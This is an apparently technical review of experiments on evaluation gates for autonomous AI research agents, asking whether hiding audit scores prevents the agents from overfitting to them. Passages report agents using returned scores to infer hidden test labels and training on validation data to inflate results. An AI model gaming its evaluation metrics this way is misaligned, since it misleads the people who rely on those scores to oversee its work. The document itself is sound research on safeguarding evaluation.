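A strict enough acceptance test was sufficient to prevent false promotions here, even when the agent could see every audit score. REUSE, which hid the scores, made no false promotions, while best-of-K made 75. But the two gates also used different standards for acceptance, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding scores. According to the appendix, all seven of REUSE's rivals disclosed their audit scores. Among these, the PACE-style gate used a different standard from best-of-K and made 4 false promotions. The Bonferroni-style gate made none, including among 194 promotions with the larger audit.

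REUSE gained 7.02 points, compared with 2.35 for the Bonferroni-style gate. The hidden scores are unlikely to explain this difference either. Under REUSE, the agent improved a draft using the development data and submitted it to the audit only once it looked clearly better than the current program. In ten further runs, it submitted about four times per run. A large improvement passes a strict test much more easily than a small one, and the two gates' tests were about equally strict. On the fourth submission after two promotions, with one candidate per submission, REUSE's sign test has a level of about 0.000035, compared with 0.000031 for every Bonferroni-style test.

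Sun and colleagues also ran REUSE without the drafts, testing one candidate in every round and still hiding the scores. This version averaged 1.0 promotions per run with the smaller audit and 3.3 with the larger. The Bonferroni-style gate, which disclosed everything, averaged more, at 1.3 and 6.5.

The optimism gaps are harder to interpret. The difference between 0.43 and 0.05 points is a little over twice its likely margin of error, assuming the two sets of runs are independent. Part of the 0.43-point gap would have arisen even with hidden scores, because a gate that repeatedly picks the best of eight noisy results favours lucky ones. The experiment does not separate that effect from anything the agent learned by reading the scores. The difference between the Bonferroni-style gate's 0.21 and REUSE's 0.05 is well within the noise.

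Even the 0.43 is small, given that best-of-K disclosed up to 1,600 scores per run and reached almost the same true gain as REUSE. This agent may have had little use for audit scores because it already had detailed feedback from ten times as many development examples and could only adjust a short list of settings. A stronger agent that writes its own code would have more ways to exploit the scores.

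Sun and colleagues also ran REUSE with and without its audit test, after reducing the development data to 500 examples and lowering the standard for submitting a draft. In both versions, the agent saw only decisions, not scores. With the test, the gate rejected all nine submissions that brought no real improvement, and none of its 47 promotions was false. Without the test, there were six false promotions in ten runs. This supports having a gate, but it doesn't show whether the agent should see scores. To test that, they would have needed to run REUSE again with the same drafts and the same test, but with the scores visible.

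### An audit between the loop and a blind set

Decision-only feedback could still leak enough information for an agent to overfit to the audit over a long run. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a three-tier protocol that can test for this. Its experiments ran loops modelled on Karpathy's *autoresearch*, mainly with Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent. The four tasks were to train a small language model, tune one to follow instructions, tune another for mathematics, and improve a program that prompts a model. Each run lasted 300 iterations.

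Each task had an in-loop metric, an audit and a blind set, all from different data. In the mathematics task, for example, the agent tried to raise the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The audit used science questions and harder mathematics problems, and the blind set was another collection of word problems. The researchers scored the blind set once, after the run ended.

In this design the audit does not approve individual changes. The loop keeps a change if it improves the in-loop metric, and every ten iterations the software compares the total in-loop gain with the total gain on the audit. If the in-loop gain is too far ahead, the software restores the last version that passed this check and sends the agent a standard notice without any numbers. This happened 2.7 times per run on average. If no more than three of the 30 checks lead to a reversion, there are about 4,500 possible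 histories, so the decisions carry only about 12 bits. (The researchers also used early audit readings to set the threshold, which could add a little.)

He and colleagues divided the gains on the audit and on the blind set by the in-loop gain. A ratio of 1 means that the whole in-loop gain carried over. Their own method combines the reversions with two measures that push the agent towards more varied ideas. Averaged over the tasks, the ratios were:

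| Method | Reads the audit | Audit ratio | Blind ratio | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | no | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Penalty for repeated ideas | no | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Reward for varied ideas | no | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Own method without reversions | no | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Choice of the checkpoint with the best audit result | yes | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Reversions only | yes | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
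| Own method in full | yes | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.05 |

If the decisions had leaked much about the audit, methods with access to it should have lost noticeably more on the blind set than methods without. Those with access lost 0.05, and those without lost 0.03 or 0.04. He and colleagues attribute the whole drop to differences between the benchmarks. A leak could account for about 0.01, but even that may only reflect that methods with higher ratios have more to lose. As a share of the audit ratio, the losses were 6% to 8% with access and 6% to 7% without. With three runs for most tasks and five for one, a difference this small could easily be chance.

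The few reversions and the notices, which contained no scores, therefore seem to have leaked little. No version of the loop showed the agent its audit scores, so the results don't establish whether disclosure would have leaked more. They also don't establish that the audit caused most of the improvement. Reversions alone raised the audit ratio from 0.44 to 0.67, but the measures to encourage more varied ideas raised it to 0.71 without using the audit.

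The much larger loss was between the in-loop metric, which the agent could see, and the audit. In the plain loop, more than half of the in-loop gain did not carry over to the audit. Mismatched benchmarks explain only part of this loss, because a random search on the same tasks had audit ratios of 0.74 to 0.81. That search drew its edits from a fixed list and did not adapt them to earlier results. Its in-loop gains were about half as large, so it may have found mainly the easy improvements that carry over anyway. The comparison still suggests that adapting to a visible score can produce gains that do not carry over. But visibility was not the only difference between the two scores, because the software used the in-loop metric to decide which changes to keep in all 300 iterations and consulted the audit only 30 times.

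## The experiment that hid and showed the scores of one audit

Guo and colleagues ran the same gate with its scores hidden and with its scores visible, which neither Sun and colleagues nor He and colleagues did. They used the video game Breakout and six language models, with three runs per model in each version. On average, the agents produced better programs when they could not see the scores, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The published results don't show whether the agents that saw the scores had started optimising for them.

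### How the gate worked

In Breakout, a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each run began with a weak program for playing the game and a set of tests for it. In each of ten rounds, a language model read the code, the test results and the gate's earlier feedback, then rewrote both the program and the tests. The task follows *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026), an essay about agents that improve a program by editing its rules without training a neural network.

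Guo and colleagues call their gate the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. The agent can still use its own tests for debugging, but they no longer decide which version survives. Software outside the agent's reach plays a fixed set of hidden games with the current program and with the candidate. If the current program averages b and the candidate averages c, SEAL accepts the candidate when

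c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ·|b|)

Here ρ sets a tolerance in proportion to the current score, and δ_min is the smallest tolerance allowed. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and δ_min is 1. If the current program averages 20, SEAL accepts any candidate that averages at least 18. When SEAL rejects a candidate, it restores the previous program and tests, and the agent learns only that the candidate was rejected.

Unlike REUSE, SEAL blocks only clear declines, and small declines can add up because each candidate is compared only with the latest accepted version. With the 10% tolerance in this example, five accepted candidates, each 10% worse than the one before, would lower the score from 20 to about 12.

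The researchers measured deployment performance separately, as the final program's average score over 30 complete games. These games had altered dynamics, such as a chance that the game repeats the player's last action instead of carrying out the new one. Neither the agent nor the gate received these results.

In the version with visible scores, which Guo and colleagues call "leaky-anchor", the audit and the acceptance rule stayed the same, but the agent also received numerical audit scores after a rejection. It received no scores when the gate accepted its change, so the disclosure was limited.

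Four other versions had no external audit. One accepted every change. Another let the agent make its tests stricter but not weaker, and a third required the program to beat a trivial baseline. The last used the agent's own tests to accept or reject changes and, like SEAL, restored the previous version after a rejection.

Guo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for an external audit. Suppose a gate relies only on evidence that the agent can see, such as the agent's own test results. The rate at which the gate rejects sound candidates and the rate at which it accepts harmful ones must then add up to at least 1 − TV. Here TV is the total variation distance, which measures from 0 to 1 how much the evidence differs between sound and harmful candidates. If TV is 0.2, meaning the evidence looks nearly the same for both, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8. An external audit can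 help by adding evidence that separates sound candidates from harmful ones. But this argument is not a reason to hide the scores, since the gate has the same evidence whether or not the agent sees it.

### Results with hidden and visible scores

The table shows the final program's deployment performance, averaged over three runs. The number after each ± is the half-range, or half the difference between the best and worst runs.

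| Model | No gate | Gate, scores visible | Gate, scores hidden | Hidden minus visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 28.0 ± 1.4 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 2.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 11.4 ± 10.1 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 2.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 17.5 ± 6.1 | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 8.3 ± 1.3 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 6.9 |
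| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 12.7 ± 7.7 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 22.4 |

Five models had a higher average when the scores were hidden, and the sixth had the same average either way. Guo and colleagues conclude that showing the scores has no benefit and can weaken the gate considerably, and that hiding them is an important part of SEAL's design.

No model did better when shown the audit's scores, although accurate outside scores should have been valuable to these agents. Otherwise, they had only the gate's decisions and tests they had written themselves, and those tests were poor guides to deployment performance.

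All these programs played fairly poorly. A random player scores 1.7 and the human reference score is 30.5, but the game's maximum is 864. Weng reports that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, wrote a program that reached this maximum. The results aren't directly comparable, because Codex had much richer in-loop feedback, including the game score, logs and video replays, and its program did not have to cope with the altered dynamics. Still, they show that these experiments covered only a small part of the possible range. Hiding the scores gained at most a few extra bricks for the three models where the gap between hidden and visible scores was 2 to 3.4 points.

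### How large the effect is

Guo and colleagues do not average their results across models. Weighting each model equally gives averages of about 9.1 with no gate, 15.4 with visible scores and 21.5 with hidden scores. The gate therefore added about 12 points with hidden scores and about half as much, 6 points, with visible scores.

Most of the gap comes from Doubao. Without that model, the averages were 7.1, 15.9 and 18.8, and about three quarters of the benefit remained.

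Doubao's results also varied far more than those of any other model. Its best and worst runs with hidden scores were 52 points apart. Since those runs averaged 35.1, the best must have scored over 52 and the worst under 18. With visible scores, Doubao averaged 12.7, which was not unusual for this model, as it averaged between 7.6 and 9.3 in the three versions that put conditions on its own tests or used them as the gate. The large difference between the hidden and visible averages may therefore be due more to one or two exceptionally good runs with hidden scores than to any harm from showing them.

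For every model, the range from one half-range below the average to one half-range above it overlaps between the two versions. The individual GPT-5.5 runs could still be fully separate, because an average need not lie in the middle of its range. The average difference across the six models is 6.1 points, with a rough standard error of about 4, estimated from the half-ranges by assuming that runs vary normally. Without Doubao, the difference is 2.9 points, with a standard error of about 3. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

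The consistent direction of the differences is somewhat stronger evidence. If disclosure made no difference, each of the five models without a tie would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and all five would differ in the same direction one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. The result is suggestive but doesn't meet the usual 5% standard.

The tie is also odd because DeepSeek's average and half-range are the same to one decimal place in both versions, which would be a considerable coincidence for two independent sets of runs. The scores on its own final tests differ slightly, at 0.98 with hidden audit scores and 1.00 with visible ones. Guo and colleagues do not comment on the match.

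They tested disclosure only on Breakout. On Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Space Invaders, they compared using SEAL to using no gate for four of the models. SEAL did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. DeepSeek's average on Ms. Pac-Man, for example, rose from 204 to 1,092. This is good evidence that the gate is useful on more than one game, but it doesn't show whether the gate should hide its scores.

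Guo and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the main Breakout runs. They did not match the number of candidates that agents proposed in each version, so some of the differences could reflect extra search. The amount of search can change which method looks best. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of evolving programs with language models. On one task, the method that looked worst when they started the search once was the best when they started it forty times.

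### How much comes from keeping the old version

Guo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on Breakout to rule out extra search as the reason for SEAL's success. Each version got the same number of proposals. The comparison covered four models and had no version with visible scores. In the table below, the figures for the matched runs come from Guo and colleagues, and the second row averages the same four models' results from the main experiment.

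| Average deployment performance | No gate | Agent's own tests as gate | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched number of proposals | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Main experiment, same four models | 7.5 | 10.1 | 18.3 |

In the matched runs, a gate that used the agent's own unreliable tests achieved about 80% of SEAL's improvement over no gate. Both gates keep the old program when they reject a new one. Agents found similarly good programs in all three conditions, but without a gate, later edits lowered their scores by an average of 6.9 points from their best result. The average drop was 0.5 points with the agent's own tests as the gate and 0.4 with SEAL.

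A DeepSeek run without a gate shows how this happens. The agent's deployment score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the agent kept passing almost all of its own tests. With SEAL, in the run described earlier, the same model's score stayed at 13.8 while the gate rejected 19 candidates in a row.

The gate restores the previous program after a rejection, which could explain why it keeps much of its benefit when the agent can see the scores. It offers the same protection against later damage as the gate with hidden scores, at least as long as the agent has not learned to get harmful changes past the audit.

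This mechanism appears to explain less of SEAL's benefit in the main experiment, where the gate based on the agent's own tests achieved only about a quarter of SEAL's improvement for the same four models. Because the two experiments gave different results, it is hard to say how much of SEAL's benefit comes from retention. The differences also give a rough idea of how unstable the results are. With its own tests as the gate, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.2 in the main experiment and 19.9 in the matched one. With SEAL, MiniMax scored 13.5 in the main experiment and 2.5 in the matched one. These changes are larger than the gaps between hidden and visible scores for the same models, which were 6.9 and 2.1 points. The matched experiment may have used a different number of proposals, so chance may not explain the whole change.

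### Whether the agents aimed at the audit

Even if showing the scores lowered deployment performance, that would not necessarily mean the agents had changed their target. An agent might learn to satisfy the audit, so that its audit score rises while its deployment performance falls. But seeing the scores could also make an agent search badly and never find a good program, in which case both scores would stay low. Researchers need to know how both scores changed from round to round to tell which happened.

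For the version with visible scores, Guo and colleagues report the final deployment performance and the agent's final score on its own tests, but no audit scores or peak deployment performance. A high peak followed by a decline would suggest that harmful changes had got past the gate, while a low peak would suggest that the agent had failed to find good programs.

A second audit would help to identify overfitting to the audit sample. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker uses numerical scores from an audit that stays the same from round to round to choose its next update. The experimenters then subtract its progress on a fresh audit from its progress on the reused one. In the Breakout experiment, researchers could play new games under the audit's conditions and calculate this gap for the versions with hidden and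 visible scores. A larger gap with visible scores would be evidence that disclosure caused overfitting.

The agents had little numerical feedback to exploit. They submitted one candidate per round, so they could see audit scores at most ten times in a run, and scores shown after the tenth round would come too late to influence anything. In the matched experiment, SEAL rejected eight candidates each from DeepSeek, Gemini and MiniMax, but only three from GPT-5.5. If the main experiment was similar, GPT-5.5 saw audit scores about three times per run, yet it had the second-largest gap between hidden and visible scores. By comparison, the random-guess attack needed a thousand scores to gain ten points on 10,000 items.

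The agents saw so few scores that they probably didn't work out the quirks of particular audit games. An agent could still have decided to aim for a higher audit score after seeing just one. But it couldn't see the hidden games or their settings, so it would have had few obvious ways to raise the score except by playing Breakout better.

One result does hint at a change in behaviour. When Kimi could see the audit scores, its final program scored only 0.43 on its own tests, compared with 1.00 when the scores were hidden. No other model scored below 0.75 on its own tests in any version of the Breakout experiment. Kimi may have started to follow the audit score and neglected its own tests, or it may have written harder tests. The agent's reasoning or successive edits could show which happened, but Guo and colleagues do not describe them for these runs. The code and the supplementary materials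 mentioned in their paper do not appear to be public as of December 2026, and there seems to be no direct replication or published reply.

### Other explanations for the gap

Chance is the simplest alternative explanation, and using the same random seeds does not remove it. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reports eight runs of one search method on 120 tasks, all with the same random seed and starting samples. The scores still differed on 23 tasks because the language model's responses varied. By a strict count, each run solved between 58 and 64 tasks. Different starting samples would have added more variation. In a Breakout run, a different edit in the first round can change every later round, so averages over three runs can easily differ by chance.

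The scores might also have changed how the agents searched without giving them a new target. An agent told only "reject" may try a completely different approach, while one told that its candidate scored 8 against the current program's 14 may keep adjusting the same idea, even if that idea cannot work. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), a study of language models that optimise code and other designs, found that in-loop feedback helps in areas the models already know well and can destabilise the search in unfamiliar ones. If the same applies to audit scores in Breakout, disclosing them could do harm even if the agent never tried to exploit the audit.

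Other experiments with in-loop scores suggest that seeing the numbers makes little difference to a search. Jiang, Ding and Zhu (2026), in *DeltaEvolve*, tested this with a system that shows a language model some of its best earlier programs and asks for a better one. They ran it on five tasks with the programs' scores visible, then with the scores removed from the prompt. These were the results for the best program in each case, with higher numbers being better:

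| Task | Best programs, scores visible | Best programs, scores hidden | Random programs, scores visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimisation | 2.642 | 2.578 | 1.429 |
| Hexagon packing | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.786 |
| Symbolic regression | 3.265 | 3.179 | 2.576 |
| Solving differential equations | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.803 |
| Efficient convolution | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.550 |

Removing the numbers changed the results by less than 3%. Showing the model randomly chosen earlier programs, with their scores, worsened the results far more. The search therefore depended mainly on which programs the software kept and showed to the model.

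Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination*, went further and never showed scores to the model that proposes edits. The model sees only the task and the current program, and suggests several separate edits. Software then tests different combinations of these edits and keeps the one with the highest score. On the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, this method reached a set target in fewer steps than rival methods that use scores to guide the model. This shows that a search can succeed when scores are used only to select among combinations of edits, and the model never sees them. The result does not show that seeing scores harmed the rival methods, because they differed in other ways too.

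If in-loop scores matter so little once selection is in place, it would be surprising for a few audit scores to halve the benefit of a gate. But Jiang and colleagues attached scores to earlier programs that the model could read and build on, while Guo and colleagues disclosed them only after a failed attempt, which might affect the search differently.

Anchoring is another possibility. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one, and *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence of similar shifts in language models' estimates, negotiations and decisions. An agent that has just seen a score of 8 might treat 10 as a good result and make cautious changes when the program needs a new design. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that sensitivity to such numbers varies between models, which would fit the uneven gaps in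 the Breakout table, but so would chance. The evidence for anchoring comes mostly from models that give estimates or make choices, which is a different kind of task from writing a game-playing program over ten rounds.

### A similar comparison on another task

The closest thing to a replication is a small experiment by Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*. Their agent edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. Simulated visitors responded to four features: whether the site had a clear prompt to act, page size, the number of sign-up steps and text length. The gate accepted a change only if it increased sign-ups, and otherwise restored the previous version.

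In one version, the agent learned the gate's decision, the change in sign-ups and the current total. In the other, it learned only the decision. Park and Choi ran each version three times, for six rounds per run. The site started with about 33 sign-ups and finished with these totals:

| What the agent saw | Three runs | Average | Changes accepted, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and numbers | 130, 117, 92 | 113.0 | 2.7 |
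| Decision only | 122, 104, 104 | 110.0 | 3.0 |

The two versions performed about equally well. The share of proposed changes that failed to increase sign-ups was also similar, at 56% with the numbers and 50% without. Park and Choi conclude that most of the benefit came from the gate's access to real results, although they do not rule out some effect of the numbers.

This is weak evidence against the Breakout result. The site finished with an average of 76.7 sign-ups when it accepted every change, and about 33 more with the decision-only gate. If disclosing the scores had removed half of that gain, as it did on average in Breakout, the version that showed them would have finished about 17 sign-ups below the decision-only version. With three runs of each version, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 13, so the experiment could have missed an effect of that size.

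The website experiment also cannot test for overfitting to the audit. The gate's sign-up count was itself the result Park and Choi wanted to improve, so there was no separate deployment measure for the agent to neglect. The count also had no random noise from round to round, so there were no lucky scores to exploit. The experiment can test whether seeing the numbers disrupts the search itself, and it found no sign of that. Park and Choi warn that over a much longer run, an agent could use the numbers to work out how much weight the simulator gives to each of the four features.

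## Experiments that vary how much feedback research agents receive

The Breakout and website experiments each covered one task, with three runs of each version. Bertran and colleagues made a similar comparison on eight machine-learning tasks, giving agents either a numerical score or a single bit after each attempt. The agents did about equally well either way, and those that saw scores did not noticeably overfit. Several other experiments have varied what research agents are told, but most also changed something else.

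### One bit in place of a score

The eight tasks included predicting income from census records, judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising photographs and modelling text. On each task, Anthropic's Claude Opus edited a training script, trained a model and asked for feedback based on a validation set. This set was both the in-loop metric and the audit, so hiding its scores left the agent with no external score. A holdout set from the same source served as the blind set.

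The one-bit version, adapted from Blum and Hardt's Ladder, works as follows:

1. Software outside the agent's workspace stores the best model so far and its validation score. At the start it has neither.
2. The agent trains a model and submits it.
3. The software scores the model on the validation set. If the score beats the stored one, the software stores the new model and replies "improved". Otherwise it replies "not improved".
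4. The run ends after 50 submissions or seven improvements, whichever comes first, and the software returns the stored model.

The limits in the last step keep the number of possible histories small. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so by the time of improvement number j there are at most N_j = C(49, j−1) ways the earlier replies could have gone. Bertran and colleagues split the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the seven improvements and apply the counting bound to each:

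ε_j = √(ln(2 · N_j / (0.05/7)) / (2n))

For a validation set of 5,000 examples, the first stored model's score is within 2.4 points of its true accuracy. By the seventh improvement, there are about 14 million possible histories, and the margin has grown to 4.7 points. Revealing fifty scores to three decimal places would raise the margin to almost 19 points.

For plain accuracy, a sharper inequality narrows the margins further, especially when accuracy is high. These are the results for the final models on the five classification tasks, all with one-bit feedback:

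| Task | Validation examples | Improvements | Validation accuracy | Margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression (synthetic data) | 20,000 | 7 | 74.9% | 2.1 |
| Census income | 50,000 | 7 | 81.9% | 1.2 |
| Film-review sentiment | 20,000 | 4 | 94.3% | 1.0 |
| ImageNet photographs | 25,000 | 7 | 66.0% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5,000 | 7 | 93.9% | 2.5 |

Validation and holdout accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, within the guaranteed margins on all five tasks. The guarantee does not cover the other three tasks because it requires scores with a fixed range, which theirs lack.

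On all eight tasks, the agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat the agents that saw scores, as measured on holdout data. Bertran and colleagues ran each version three times and graphed the results, but did not test whether the small differences could be due to chance. The result is good evidence that hiding the scores did not make performance much worse, but weak evidence that it improved performance.

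The agents did need some feedback. On the gene-expression data, their first attempts scored roughly 57% to 62%, well below the 74.9% they eventually reached with one-bit feedback. Bertran and colleagues suggest that one bit was enough because agents mostly choose between quite different approaches, and the better approach often scores much higher.

### Describing a winning strategy in 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues wanted to explain why repeated use of a validation set often does little harm. They hypothesise that a successful strategy usually consists of a few familiar choices, such as a type of network, a learning rate and a batch size. A description of those choices can be very short, so it has little room for information about the quirks of particular validation examples.

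They tested this on runs in which the agent saw full scores. Some of these runs lasted several hundred iterations. Whenever a run improved on its best result, a second agent read the record and described the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or fragments of words). A third agent received only this description and the training data, not the validation set, the original code or the record of the run.

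There were 41 improved models across the eight tasks. The third agent's model came within 5% of the original's validation result, or beat it, in 38 cases with either length of description. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. In a control test on six tasks, agents with an empty description did only about as well as a first attempt, so the descriptions carried useful information. One strategy for training a language model still worked when its description was compressed to 16 tokens, but the eight-token description left out the batch size and other settings, and performance dropped sharply.

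The formal guarantee for this test is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a 32-token message permits an error of about 20 points on 5,000 examples, because the bound treats every string of tokens as equally likely. The bound also covers only the copied model, not the original. The experimental result is more informative, although a 5% tolerance would miss slight overfitting, because if the original had 94% accuracy, a copy could score 4.7 points lower and still pass.

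The holdout set provides more direct evidence. In the runs with visible scores, validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight tasks. The error was far below the theoretical worst case, which was almost 19 points after 50 scores on the smaller sets.

Both tests rely on the agent knowing nothing about the validation examples except through the feedback, but Claude may have seen some of these public datasets during training. Bertran and colleagues tried to limit this, for example by forbidding pretrained models on ImageNet. They also point out that the agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best result, but acknowledge that datasets newer than the model would be a better test.

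### When agents had the validation data

In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues tried to produce overfitting. They gave the agents the validation examples and answers, and told them their only objective was to maximise the validation result. For five of the tasks they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, and for some they used data with wrong labels, which reward memorisation.

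The agents responded by training on the validation data. Some fine-tuned a finished model on it, and others mixed it into the training set. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. This is a strict threshold for overfitting, since a model with 90% holdout accuracy would need more than 99% validation accuracy to meet it.

Agents given a 128-token description of the strategy failed to reproduce the validation result at each of the 38 checkpoints with false gains. They also failed at 6 of the other 64, so this test for overfitting caught every case and wrongly flagged 9% of the rest. A developer could use it without a blind set, but would need another agent to repeat the training.

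These agents clearly pursued the validation score, as the researchers had told them to. The experiment does not show whether the instruction alone would have caused this, because the agents also had the validation data and often a much smaller validation set. Giving agents the same instruction but only numerical scores would have separated these causes. The experiment therefore tests the effect of disclosing validation items rather than a score.

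### Reading the result in both directions

The one-bit experiment is reassuring for developers who want to hide audit scores. Its agents found equally good models even without a numeric in-loop score, so an agent that keeps a detailed in-loop metric and loses only the audit score should have less trouble.

This may not hold on unfamiliar tasks. Most of the eight tasks were standard machine learning problems, where Claude already knew which methods tend to work. The agents also had plenty of training data and could run their own experiments on it. In the Breakout experiment, the agents had only unreliable tests of their own, but they too did no better when they saw audit scores.

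The same experiment is also reassuring about showing scores, because agents with ordinary instructions, validation sets of at least 5,000 examples and no access to the answers did not visibly overfit. Bertran and colleagues had told these agents to try a range of approaches and choose between them using the metric. However, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that Anthropic's research agents used the scores they got back to infer hidden test labels.

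The one-bit experiment could not detect overfitting to the audit's distribution, because its blind set came from the same source as its validation set. In Breakout, the deployment games had altered dynamics, so visible scores could have harmed performance there in ways the one-bit experiment would have missed.

### Noisy evaluation that looked like overfitting

Longer searches give an agent more opportunity to overfit. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran agents for 72 hours on 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Eight agents worked in parallel and built on one another's best programs, all using Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

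In earlier studies of similar systems, results on the test set peaked early and then declined, which researchers attributed to overfitting. But the agents in those studies chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that much of the apparent overfitting was noise. A program could get a high score through a lucky split of the data or a bug in the evaluation code, and later agents would build on that program.

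Their alternative, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, divides the labelled data once, before the search begins:

- The agents train on 80% of the data, with its labels.
- Software uses another 10%, the search set, to score every program. The agents see each score but not the labels.
- The last 10% is a selection set. Software uses it to choose the final program after the search has ended.

The competition's test set is the blind set. This design hides the answers and the selection results, but it still discloses a score for every program. The table shows the average percentage of human competitors that the chosen program beat, with standard errors of about four points:

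| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents' own evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The gap was 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72. Elsewhere in the paper, Hambardzumyan and colleagues give smaller gains of 13.0 and 18.4 points. With the fixed evaluation, the agents kept improving between 24 and 72 hours, even though they had a fifth less training data.

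Hambardzumyan and colleagues then compared choosing the final program by its score on the search set with choosing it by its score on an untouched selection set. If the agents had overfitted to the search set, the program chosen by search score should have done clearly worse on the test set, but the difference was small. This comparison alone would not rule out overfitting, because a fresh selection set cannot help if every program has overfitted to the same degree. But test performance also kept rising when they chose by search score, which would be surprising if the agents were mainly learning the quirks of the search set.

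They conclude that evaluation noise caused the earlier declines, but add that true overfitting could still become a problem with more computing power. Their results match Bertran and colleagues' finding that agents can see many scores without much harm, provided software computes the scores consistently and the labels stay hidden. However, every version of the system gave its agents scores, so the experiment did not test whether hiding them would have helped. The large gain came from several changes made together, including a fixed split, external scoring and a separate selection set.

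### A hidden split for independent attempts

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found a much smaller benefit from hiding validation labels. They used the open language model GLM 5.2 and 29 competitions of the same kind. In the basic version, the agent made several independent attempts within 12 hours. In each attempt it chose its own validation data and reported a score, and software submitted the attempt with the best reported score.

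The researchers measured how much this choice cost. They compared the chosen attempt with the one that did best on the hidden test set, and called the difference the selection gap. They then tried three changes. The first was to set aside a validation split in advance and hide its labels. The second was to add strict rules about validation to the agent's instructions. The third was to have one agent build a simple baseline program first, so that all the later attempts could start from its validation method. The table again gives the percentage of human competitors beaten:

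| Version | Chosen attempt | Best attempt | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own validation data | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Hidden validation labels | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| Strict validation rules | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Shared baseline | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

Hiding the labels narrowed the gap by about a point, but the 95% intervals overlap heavily, at 3.7 to 7.4 with the labels visible and 2.4 to 5.9 with them hidden. The chosen attempt was also about a point worse, possibly because the agent had less data to train on. Brilliantov and colleagues say they cannot draw strong conclusions from these figures.

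This experiment tests how scores affect the choice among finished attempts, and provides little evidence on whether they misdirect a search. Each attempt started from scratch, so a score from one could not influence the next. That may explain why the hidden split had a much smaller effect here than in the 72-hour searches. A falsely high score could lead to a bad final choice, but no later agent would build on the faulty program.

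Brilliantov and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that the selection gap arises because the agent compares scores from different validation splits. The shared baseline fits this explanation, since it gave the attempts a common method and had the smallest gap. But it also reduced the quality of the best attempt by almost five points, so a more reliable choice did not produce a better result. In a separate test with a 24-hour limit, an agent working in one long session had a gap of 1.9 points, compared with 6.8 for independent attempts.

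### What agents gain from richer feedback

A score can leave out information that an agent needs. *Discover, Falsify, Revise* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write models to predict how cells respond to drugs. On one dataset, a search guided by scores chose a model whose predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.3153. Swapping one drug for another did not change the model's predictions. A model that never received the drug's identity did almost as well, at 0.3142, so the agent could not tell from the score that its model had ignored the drug.

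Li and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of feedback on another dataset of cell responses. One group of agents received performance measures and learning curves. The other also received errors for different groups of cases, checks of the source code, and tests of how much the model's error rose when the software swapped the drug or its dose. The researchers call this second kind "audit-enriched" feedback, but it came from development data, so in this report's terms it enriched the in-loop metric. The agents saw no audit scores from the two held-out sets.

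The experiment had five pairs of runs, with five new models in each run. The richer feedback reduced the mean squared error by 9.6% on one held-out set and 6.1% on the other. Correlation rose by 0.0024 (95% interval −0.0013 to 0.0060) and 0.0015 (−0.0005 to 0.0034). Both intervals include zero, although another common method gives intervals that do not. The average gains in correlation stayed positive when the researchers left out any one pair. The improvement is plausible but uncertain, and the richer feedback used about twice as many tokens.

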